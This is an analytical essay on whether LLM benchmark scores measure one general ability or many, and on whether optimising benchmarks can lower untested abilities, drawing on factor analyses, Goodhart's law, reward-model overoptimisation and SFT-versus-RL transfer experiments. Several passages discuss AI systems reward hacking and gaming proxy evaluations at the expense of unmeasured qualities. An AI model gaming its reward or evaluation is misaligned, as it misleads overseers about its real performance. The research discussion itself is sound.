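According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component of the index's data accounts for about half the variance. The second component is barely larger than chance would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at computer use or office tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this as a description of Claude, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, with GPT-5 at the opposite end.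 Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which can strengthen patterns already in the data.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must improve each one separately. They do so because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together.

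AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

A small calculation shows how unrelated skills can produce a strong correlation. Suppose reading contracts and solving geometry problems have nothing in common, and a developer has to pay for each separately. Developers with more money spend more on both:

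contracts = budget + noise A

geometry = budget + noise B

Across all models, the budget has a variance of 4, the two noise terms each have a variance of 1, and all three are independent, so each skill has a variance of 5. The two skills share only the budget, so their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is 4. Their correlation is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. With five such skills, the first component would account for 84% of the variance, which is about what researchers find in real scores.

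Among models with the same budget, only the noise differs. The two noise terms are independent, so the correlation between the skills is 0.

A laboratory choosing between versions of one model is close to this second case, because the versions have similar size, data and cost. The correlation of 0.8 across the industry is therefore no reason to expect the version that is better at geometry to be better at reading contracts. In the example, it is as likely to be worse as better. This is weaker than premise 4, because a loop that selected for geometry would leave contract reading unchanged on average. Selection would systematically lower contract reading only if the two skills competed.

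Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability governed everything. But they might buy such data even if training on it improved other skills too. The real world could also lie between the two, with some abilities closely linked and others separate.

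### Removing size and release date

If budgets explain the general factor, it should shrink when researchers compare models of similar size or age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this on 4,395 openly available models. He used 19 kinds of task from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, including detecting sarcasm and tracking objects that people swap. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After he subtracted the score that a model's size alone would predict, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

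In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the test scores shared. The logarithm of a model's size predicted 47% of the variation in that factor, so much of what looked like general ability reflected model size. Size isn't an ability, although it may help a model acquire many abilities.

Kearns's "structured capabilities" model therefore gives size its own place:

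ability = weight × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × ability + error

There are several abilities, each with its own weight, so model size can affect some more than others. Kearns also stretched the score scale at both ends, because a model can't score above 100% and guessing keeps it from scoring near 0. Three main factors then replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the communal variance.

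Most of that change seems to come from the rescaling. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the three factors' shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. All three factors in the structured model still tracked size. The model predicted scores on tasks he had held back with a smaller average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance. His study is good evidence that size contributes to the general factor, but weaker evidence that the structured model has found the separate abilities underneath.

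Release date has a similar effect. In Zhu's data, it predicted about half the variation in the leading factor, and controlling for it lowered that factor's share of the communal variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive.

A large general factor therefore remains after these corrections, as we would expect in the deep world. It could also remain in the contingent world, because size and date are only rough substitutes for a budget. Two models of the same size and age may differ greatly in the quality of their training data. Zhu found that the amount of computing used in training added little once he had removed the effect of release date, which counts somewhat against the budget explanation. But he had computing figures for only some of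 the models, and developers pay for other things besides computing.

### Whether the general factor is declining

Krakauer suggests that the general factor has been breaking up. He grouped models by release date and calculated each group's first component on four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component |
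|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last group includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks laboratories stopped using the same approach and began to specialise. But he acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a second dimension, and parallel analysis did not confirm one in any group large enough to test.

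The correlations may also have fallen because the models in the last group are more alike in ability. The group from 2023 and early 2024 ranges from Llama 2, the weakest model on Krakauer's scale, to GPT-4. The last group includes o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which tie for the top of the scale. In the budget example, reducing the variance of the budget from 4 to 1 lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5, even though no developer has begun to specialise.

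Krakauer also reports that skills trade off against each other, which would support premise 4 directly, but his calculation can produce negative correlations even when they don't. After he removed the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights, so removing the first component was nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its scores. A student with four marks of 90 and one of 95 is below her average in four subjects, even though her higher mark in the fifth did not lower the others. If five tests have equal weights and equal remaining variances, the average correlation must be −0.25 whether or not any skill harms another.

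### Individual questions

A total score can hide differences between the questions it covers. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the same public leaderboard that Kearns used. They compared six accounts of how the answers might be related, and preferred the one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks.

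The accounts were tested by predicting held-back answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The preferred account scored 0.95, and a general factor alone scored 0.90. An account with six unrelated benchmark factors and no general factor also scored 0.95. The general factor therefore added little to the prediction of individual answers, though it did help reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. The separate factors may reflect each benchmark's format rather than distinct abilities.

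Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few original models, so 4,000 models provide less evidence than 4,000 independent ones would. They also found that some post-training practices can raise scores on some benchmarks and lower them on others, which would not happen if a single ability raised every score.

*BenchMIRT*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate how hard each question is and how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. It also allows a question to depend on more than one ability. Ai2 applied it to 100 models and over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was for. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning, and repeated runs gave the same two.

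This is evidence that scores on different reasoning benchmarks are correlated, at least in contrast to scores on safety benchmarks. But only six of the 16 benchmarks tested reasoning, while the other ten tested safety. A broader set of reasoning tests might have split into several dimensions.

WMDP, a safety benchmark, tests knowledge of dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Ai2 scores models higher when they refuse or fail to provide this knowledge, so models with stronger general reasoning tended to score lower. A loop that selected models only for high WMDP scores would tend to favour weaker reasoners.

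The results of all these methods depend on which models are in the sample. The ADeLe Team, which rates questions by the abilities they demand, explains that an ability will not appear as a factor if nearly all models have it or nearly all lack it. In a class where everyone reads perfectly, every pupil gets full marks on a reading test, so the scores correlate with nothing. Factor analysis would also fail to detect the loss of an ability if all laboratories' models lost it to the same degree.

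The ADeLe Team instead chooses the abilities in advance. It uses 18 scales, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of various sciences, to rate how much of each ability a question demands. A model's results give a profile of how quickly it fails as each demand rises. The team matched these profiles to the demands of new questions to predict the success of 15 models on unfamiliar kinds of task, with accuracy between 0.73 and 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork. The newest of those models date from around the start of 2025. A model's profile depends less on its competitors under this approach, but any ability outside the 18 scales goes unrated.

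Language models can have only one to three abilities and still be uneven in their skills, though the team also calls these two claims inconsistent. For example, if two tests correlate at 0.8 and their scores follow a bell curve, two models picked at random will rank in opposite orders on the two tests about one time in five.

### What would tell the worlds apart

More correlations from the same leaderboards won't settle the matter, because both the deep world and the contingent world would produce them. The decisive test is whether improving one ability also improves another that nobody has worked on. A developer could train some copies of a model on geometry, then test all the copies on contracts. The trained copies would get better at reading contracts in the deep world and stay about the same in the contingent one. Using copies of one model holds the budget constant, apart from the cost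 of the extra training.

Epoch AI suggests a test that doesn't require training a model. The test is to find a benchmark of an unusual skill, with questions that models haven't seen, and check whether its scores follow the general dimension. If stronger models did better at a skill that no developer had tried to improve, that would be evidence for the deep world.

It is hard to know what is unusual for a model, because developers rarely disclose all their training data. The rules of an obscure card game may be new to almost everyone who takes the test, but a model's training data may include years of forum posts about them, or thousands of practice games that its developer bought. Invented languages, like those Zimmerman and colleagues used, avoid the problem of memorised answers, but a model may still have trained on other puzzles about invented languages.

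Epoch also suspects that people pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly. A collection of famous unusual tests would therefore make the contingent world look more likely than it is. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a larger budget buys more varied training data, some of which may happen to help with the unusual skill. Scores could then follow the general dimension even in the contingent world. Comparing models with similar budgets would reduce this second bias.

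A laboratory is better placed than an outsider to run Epoch's test, because it can search its own training data. It could choose an ability, keep tasks that use it out of post-training, and measure the ability in each new version of a model. If the ability rose whenever the benchmark scores did, the laboratory would have some reason to trust those scores as a guide to other untested abilities. If the ability stayed level or fell while the scores rose, the laboratory would need to test those other abilities directly.

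## When optimising a partial measure harms what it leaves out

According to Premise 4, selecting systems for their benchmark scores can lower abilities that the benchmarks don't test. Selecting for one of two unrelated skills leaves the other unchanged on average, so a decline in the untested ability must have a further cause. People often cite Goodhart's law here, but they use it for several different failures, most of which don't lower any ability.

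### Overstated gains, empty gains and losses

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model on algebra, and its score on an algebra benchmark rises from 60 to 80. If its score on fresh problems would rise only from 60 to 70, the gain is real but overstated. METR found a similar overstatement when it compared automatic coding scores with maintainers' decisions.

If the model has memorised the benchmark's answers and still gets 60 on fresh problems, its higher benchmark score doesn't reflect better reasoning. People also raise scores without improving the ability being tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests of basic skills to improve her performance rating.

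It's also possible that the model reaches 80 on fresh problems but notices false assumptions less often than it did before the training. Only this loss fits premise 4. An overstated or empty gain misleads the laboratory without making the model worse. Fresh algebra problems would expose such a gain but not the loss, which is in a different ability.

A loss in one ability doesn't by itself make the model worse overall. That depends on how much each ability has changed and how much each one matters. The argument's conclusion, that a system could get worse at what matters, holds only if the loss outweighs the gain.

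### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure tracks the goal imperfectly. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, so the team improves, but by less than the players' heights would suggest. If the goal and the error in the measure are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected gain is

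gain in score × variance of goal ÷ (variance of goal + variance of error)

If true ability and measurement error have equal variances, a candidate who scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better, so the score overstates the gain. As the error grows, the expected real gain shrinks towards zero but never becomes a loss.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that in causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other, so changing the measure may do nothing for the goal. For example, models that number the steps in their working might get more answers right, but only because better training produces both. Teaching a weak model to number its steps would then please a grader who likes numbered steps but improve nothing else. Adversarial Goodhart, in which someone games the measure, also usually improves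 the measure without improving the goal, as in the case of the Greenville teacher.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Among answers of one to three paragraphs, longer ones may explain more. But a model rewarded for length might write twenty pages, which would score higher and be less useful because nobody could find the answer in them.

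These variants explain why a score and a goal diverge, but not why training on algebra would make a model worse at something else.

### When the errors are very large

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the measure is wildly wrong. People's heights have a light tail, since nobody is ten metres tall, while book sales have a heavy tail, because a few books sell thousands of times the average.

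Their proof treats the error as independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi remove that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025). They define the score as the goal plus an error, keep only the candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, and calculate their average goal value as the threshold rises without limit.

When a score is the sum of the goal and an error, the effect of selecting for higher scores depends on how the two are distributed. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal keeps rising with the score. With variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation, each extra point of score brings 0.8 of a point of the goal on average. If the error has a heavy tail, the goal has a light one and the two are independent, the average goal among those above a threshold stays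 below a fixed limit however high the threshold is, because most of the top scorers have huge errors in their favour.

Majka and El-Mhamdi produce a loss by constructing a case in which large errors are most common among candidates with low values of the goal. For one setting of the tail, doubling the threshold cuts the average value of the goal to a quarter. Similarly, if a faulty programming test gave enormous scores to programs that crash, selecting the top scorers would mean selecting crashing programs. Rare, huge errors therefore cause a loss only if they are also concentrated among the worse candidates.

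Benchmark scores usually stop at 100%, so theorems about scores that can rise without limit don't apply to them directly. The nearest equivalent to such a rise may be gaining the last few points on a nearly saturated benchmark, which a system might be able to do only by matching errors in the answer key.

### An early experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model (a program that scores answers) in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answers it would score higher, used a small model's scores to choose among a language model's answers, and then scored the chosen answers with the large model.

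In the simpler version, the language model wrote n answers to each question and the small reward model picked its favourite. As n increased, the large model's score for the chosen answers first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, α is the initial rate of gain, and β is the rate at which damage accumulates. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more reward-model training data gave better true scores.

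Gao and colleagues point out that ordinary regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall in the true score, because under it the true score would keep rising slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stretch where the true score strictly falls as the proxy score rises, and mentions that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in training without a reward model.

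The experiment is good evidence that optimising a proxy can eventually make answers worse. It is much weaker evidence for premise 4, because the measured and true scores were two judgements of the same answers, and nobody checked whether a separate ability had declined.

### Effort that moves to the measured task

Economists have a mechanism that could push an untested ability down, which is competition for a limited resource. In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a teacher teaches basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't. The school can pay a bonus for each unit of measured achievement. If we leave out measurement error, the best bonus is

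bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

- B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking.
- C₁₂ is how much extra effort on basic skills raises the personal cost to the teacher of further effort on thinking.
- C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of effort on thinking rises as the teacher does more of it.

The ratio C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is how much effort the teacher takes away from teaching thinking for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the ratio is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If the two tasks don't affect each other, the ratio is 0 and the best bonus is 1. If preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier, the ratio might be −0.5. The best bonus would then be 1.5, which is more than the basic skills are worth by themselves.

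For most of their results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the strain on a worker depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. They acknowledge that this guarantees some effort will shift away from the other tasks whenever one task pays more. In their example, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not his care. Any bonus for punctuality leads him to put all his effort into it, because care earns him nothing. If the job is worthless without care, she does best to pay a fixed wage, even though she has a usable measure of punctuality. The proof also assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus and divide it as she asks.

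The total-effort assumption therefore produces the loss. Under the more general formula, rewarding the measured task can also help the unmeasured one.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a similar result for a machine rather than an employee. In their set-up, people value several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute always uses up some of a limited resource that all the attributes share.

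"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the machine keeps improving its objective until the state of the world stops changing, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could improve its objective further by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but reward it only for revenue and engagement quality. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The table uses invented starting values and a minimum of 0.

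| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is a good one. It turns bad after the midpoint, although the objective keeps rising.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the total is certain to fall below any given level. Pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to get bad enough. The second condition fits abilities poorly, since a language model can't do worse than noticing none of the false assumptions put to it. In the table, where no attribute can go below 0, a system that began with all four attributes at 1 would raise the total from 4 to 14.1 while reducing diversity and well-being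 to 0.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. If the machine holds the omitted attributes constant, every gain in the objective is a gain in total value, but the machine needs a way to identify those attributes. Alternatively, the designers can keep changing the objective. At the start of the example, an extra unit of revenue uses up much less of the resource than an extra unit of diversity, so rewarding revenue is sensible. Once all four attributes reach 5, the designers should stop rewarding it. This works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world only a little between the designers' reviews. A laboratory could similarly replace its benchmarks as its models improve, but it would need some idea of how the models were doing on untested abilities.

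### A calculation with transfer

So far, effort on one thing has done nothing for another. Suppose a laboratory has ten units of training effort and spends a of them on a measured skill M and the rest on an unmeasured skill U:

M = √a

U = √(10 − a + s × a)

The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. Transfer, s, is the fraction of the effort on M that also counts towards U. The laboratory wants M + U to be as large as possible, but its benchmark measures only M.

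| Transfer | Effort on M | M | U | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| s = 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |
| s = 0.5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.74 | 4.97 |
| s = 0.5 | 10 | 3.16 | 2.24 | 5.40 |

With no transfer, putting everything into M raises the benchmark score but cuts the value by nearly a third. With s = 0.5, U still falls, from 2.74 to 2.24, so premise 4 holds. But the value rises, so the laboratory was right to follow its benchmark.

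Full effort on M beats an even split once s passes about 0.25, and it beats every other division once s is at least 0.38. U still falls unless s reaches 1, where effort on M helps U as much as effort on U does. In this example, a fairly modest amount of transfer is enough to avoid the argument's conclusion, but only complete transfer would make premise 4 false.

U also never reaches 0 when s = 0.5, even if M gets all the effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem doesn't apply, because lowering U further wouldn't free anything that could raise M.

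These results depend on counting M and U equally. If U matters three times as much as M and s is 0.5, full effort on M lowers the value from 10.45 to 9.87. Transfer can also be negative if training on M partly undoes U. With s = −0.5, an even split gives a U of only 1.58.

### The multitask model applied to AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI systems directly. A designer cares about many qualities in a system's work, an evaluation covers only some of them, and the system has limited resources. The system behaves as if it gave each quality a weight:

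- covered quality: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w
- uncovered quality: (1 − λ) × w

Here w is the designer's own weight for the quality, r is the reward the evaluation attaches to it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the system's behaviour follows the evaluation. Wang and Huang prove that uncovered qualities get less effort than they would under the best division. In the ten-unit example with no transfer, if w = r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the system spends 8 units on M and 2 on U. The value is 4.24, compared with 4.47 for the best division.

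They conclude that such neglect is inherent in any finite evaluation, whatever the training method. The proof supports a weaker claim, because it compares the system with an ideal one rather than with its own predecessor. A system that goes from a U of 1 to 1.41 has improved, even though it is still below the ideal 2.24. The limited resource they describe is the computing a system uses while it works, so a system can neglect a task without losing the ability to do it. For example, a system that skimps on checking its sources may still check them well when someone asks.

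The result also depends on uncovered qualities earning no reward. A single score can reflect several qualities, as an editor's overall verdict on an article can reflect its accuracy, clarity and tone. If the score weighed every quality as the designer does, it would cause no distortion. But Wang and Huang treat a single overall score as covering one dimension of quality, no matter how sophisticated the judge.

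Wang and Huang expect the shortfall to be smaller, but not to disappear, if the effort that improves a quality the measure covers also improves one it leaves out.

They also argue that tools make the problem worse, because any two tools can interact. If every pair does, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Evaluators who add five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. This count exaggerates the problem if one general skill at combining tools is enough for most pairs. Whether it is enough is again a question about transfer.

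In Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, the party responding to the reward is the laboratory. A benchmark designer decides how much each question counts, and the laboratory then buys whatever training raises its total most cheaply. For a single question, the best weight is

weight = value × x ÷ (x + r × n)

where x is how easily training improves the answer, n is how much the result varies by luck, and r is the laboratory's dislike of risk. With x = 4 and r × n = 1, the question should count for 80% of its value to society.

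In this version, the laboratory has no fixed budget and can always do more training, at a rising cost. Each pair of questions has a joint improvability, which reflects whether training that raises performance on one also raises it on the other. Suppose one question has a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 0. If their joint improvability is 0.3, the laboratory's training raises performance on the unrewarded question by 0.3, and if it is −0.3, the same training lowers it by 0.3. Premise 4 then depends on how often joint improvability is negative.

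Instead of those numbers, Haupt and colleagues estimate how efficiently different kinds of training improve scores on each question in a standard set, using language models with 4 billion parameters. Training on worked examples was most efficient for 50.3% of the questions, reinforcement learning for 35.4% and more initial training for 14.3%. They suggest that counting all questions equally would steer laboratories towards whatever worked examples improve. Before this analysis, they removed the 16.4% of questions that were very easy, were very hard or had scores that fell as training increased. These exclusions make sense when the aim is to measure how efficiently training improves scores, but the questions with falling scores are the ones that bear on premise 4.

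Haupt and colleagues also valued the questions by what 1,500 workers wanted AI to do. On that measure, at least one general-knowledge question scored higher than every mathematics question in their sample. The researchers acknowledge that the workers' preferences leave out everyone else's interests, but the result shows that a benchmark can direct effort towards skills that some of the people affected care little about.

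### When the budget grows

Unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder and the ten-unit laboratory, AI laboratories don't have a fixed amount of effort to divide. They have repeatedly built larger models with more data and computing power.

In the earlier ten-unit example, with no transfer and an even split, M and U are both 2.24. If the laboratory then obtains 50 units and spends 90% of them on M, U still gets 5 units and stays at 2.24, while M rises to 6.71. With any budget above 50 units divided the same way, both skills exceed their original levels. The value at 50 units is 8.94, compared with 10 for an even split, so Wang and Huang's shortfall remains. They note that a growing budget is still finite at any given moment. A finite budget is enough to prove a shortfall, but it doesn't show that any ability declines from one generation of models to the next.

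A larger budget protects U only if some of it reaches U. With no transfer and all the effort on M, U is 0 at any budget. With s = 0.5 and all the effort on M, doubling the budget to 20 gives a U of 3.16, higher than the 2.74 from splitting a budget of 10 evenly.

The fixed limit is more realistic when a laboratory chooses between versions of the same model, which are similar in size and cost. It is even more realistic for an automated loop like Karpathy's, which gives every trial the same few minutes. Even in these cases, the limit causes a trade-off only if the model is close to it. A model with spare capacity could learn more algebra without getting worse at anything else, just as the recommendation system could raise all four attributes while it was well below its limit.

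Growth might also do harm by making a system better at exploiting a bad objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes produces a catastrophe, while a suitably limited one produces something valuable. The theorem is about a system's effects on the world, so it doesn't imply that the system's reasoning gets worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score at almost the same distance from where they began, and the larger one did not over-optimise more. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

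Whether selecting on benchmarks harms general reasoning therefore depends on how much training on tested tasks transfers to untested ones, and on whether the two compete for capacity that the model has run out of. Neither follows from the definition of a proxy, but a laboratory could estimate both by running the geometry-and-contracts experiment on a small model and a large one. If geometry training made only the small model worse at reading contracts, limited capacity would be the likely cause. If it made both models equally worse, the geometry training itself would be the more likely cause, and using a larger model would not prevent the harm.

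## What has happened to other abilities in trained models

Since 2025, researchers have run several experiments much like the one with geometry and contracts. They train copies of a language model on one kind of problem, usually mathematics, and test them on something else. Most compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, often from a stronger model.

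### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. A base model has had its initial training on text but no post-training. The researchers trained one copy to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions to mathematics problems, using only solutions with correct final answers. They trained another on the same problems by reinforcement learning. The table gives percentage scores.

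| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
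| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies did about equally well on AIME, but outside mathematics the imitating copy got worse on six of the eight tests, while the other copy improved on all eight.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, found similar results with two smaller models, again using the same mathematics data for both methods. Imitation raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH500 test from 40.0 to 69.2 but lowered its score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 77.6 to 30.1. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score slightly more, to 71.4, and lowered the CommonsenseQA score only to 76.1. Across both models and five non-mathematical tests, imitation lowered nine of the ten scores, while reinforcement learning lowered only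 Qwen2.5-7B's CommonsenseQA score.

Gains from reinforcement learning may not be evidence for the deep world, where improving one ability improves the rest. A base model often scores low because it doesn't answer in the form a test requires. The second model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 20.1 on CommonsenseQA before training, about what guessing would score with five options, although it got 78.5 on a school science test. It probably had some common sense that it didn't show on CommonsenseQA. Its rise to 50.5 after reinforcement learning may come more from better use of what it knew than from any new ability.

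The same doubt applies to the Transferability Index, which Huan and colleagues calculated for over 20 published reasoning models. The index divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently scored higher than those trained by imitation, which often scored below zero on tasks that need little reasoning. On those tasks, the researchers' own reinforcement-trained copy has an index of +29, but this would fall to about +5 without CoQA, where the copy's score nearly tripled from a very low start. So the experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning preserved other abilities, but weaker evidence that it improved them.

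### Training on one task after another

Laboratories rarely start again from a base model each time they want an improvement. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model that handles images and text. They trained it on seven tasks in turn, including science questions, geometry and questions about pathology images, then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam in many subjects that was not one of the seven tasks.

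Supervised fine-tuning cut the MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 30.6%. When the researchers trained a copy on all seven tasks at once instead of in turn, the score still fell to 33.2%, so the order of training wasn't the main cause. With GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the score rose slightly, to 48.3%. Scores on earlier tasks also fell less with GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the score on the science questions had dropped from a peak of 95.6% to 93.0%, compared with 95.2% to 76.1% under supervised fine-tuning.

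GRPO raised the model's MMLU-Pro score by less than one percentage point, far less than most of the gains in the mathematics experiments. One would expect this if the mathematics gains came largely from teaching base models to answer properly, which this model could already do.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a model's parameters, was ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the damage may therefore have come from taking larger steps. GRPO also learned less on one task, the pathology questions, where it raised the score from 21.8% to 41.3% while supervised fine-tuning reached 62.2%. But GRPO finished well ahead on several other tasks, so it didn't avoid forgetting merely by learning little.

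### Why imitation might do more damage

Imitation makes a model reproduce another author's wording, while reinforcement learning strengthens wording the model already produces, so one would expect imitation to change the model more. To test this, Huan and colleagues asked their trained copies to write a resignation email to a boss, then checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token (a word or part of a word) in the result. The rankings had shifted for 158 tokens in the imitation-trained copy's email but only 14 in the reinforcement-trained copy's. The shifted tokens included repeated uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are common in long mathematical solutions but of little use in a resignation email.

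However, the losses must depend more on what changed in a model than on how much it changed. Huan and colleagues also measured how far the models' internal activity had moved from the base model's. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift was 38.2 for the imitating copy in the table and 36.9 for the reinforcement-trained one. Despite these similar shifts, one copy lost 27 points on following instructions and the other lost none.

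To find out what changed, Shi and colleagues broke down the activity inside the base model and its two trained versions into a shared set of features, meaning patterns of activity that recur across many texts. Supervised fine-tuning added many new features early in training and discarded some of the base model's. Reinforcement learning mostly kept the base model's features and adjusted their strength.

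They then collected questions that the reinforcement-trained model answered correctly and the base model didn't, and picked out the features that were more active in the trained model on all five tests. They found 50 such features in Qwen3-4B. Switching them off made the trained model miss 46% of these questions on one science test. Boosting 16 such features in the base Qwen2.5-7B let it correctly answer 56% of the questions it had missed on another. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the necessary knowledge but did not use it.

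The percentages are hard to interpret on their own because the trained model starts with every one of these questions right and the base model with every one wrong. Almost any disturbance would lower the trained model's score, and it could only raise the base model's. Switching off 50 random features would show how much of the effect is specific to these features. The features did have similar effects on two tests that weren't used to choose them, which is some reason to think they are general.

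Lai and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on the arithmetic of GRPO. The model makes several attempts at each question, and GRPO gives every attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and that right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the reward. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, pushes the model towards the given answer even when the question is far too hard for it. On this account, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it leaves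 out the questions that would force arbitrary changes to the model.

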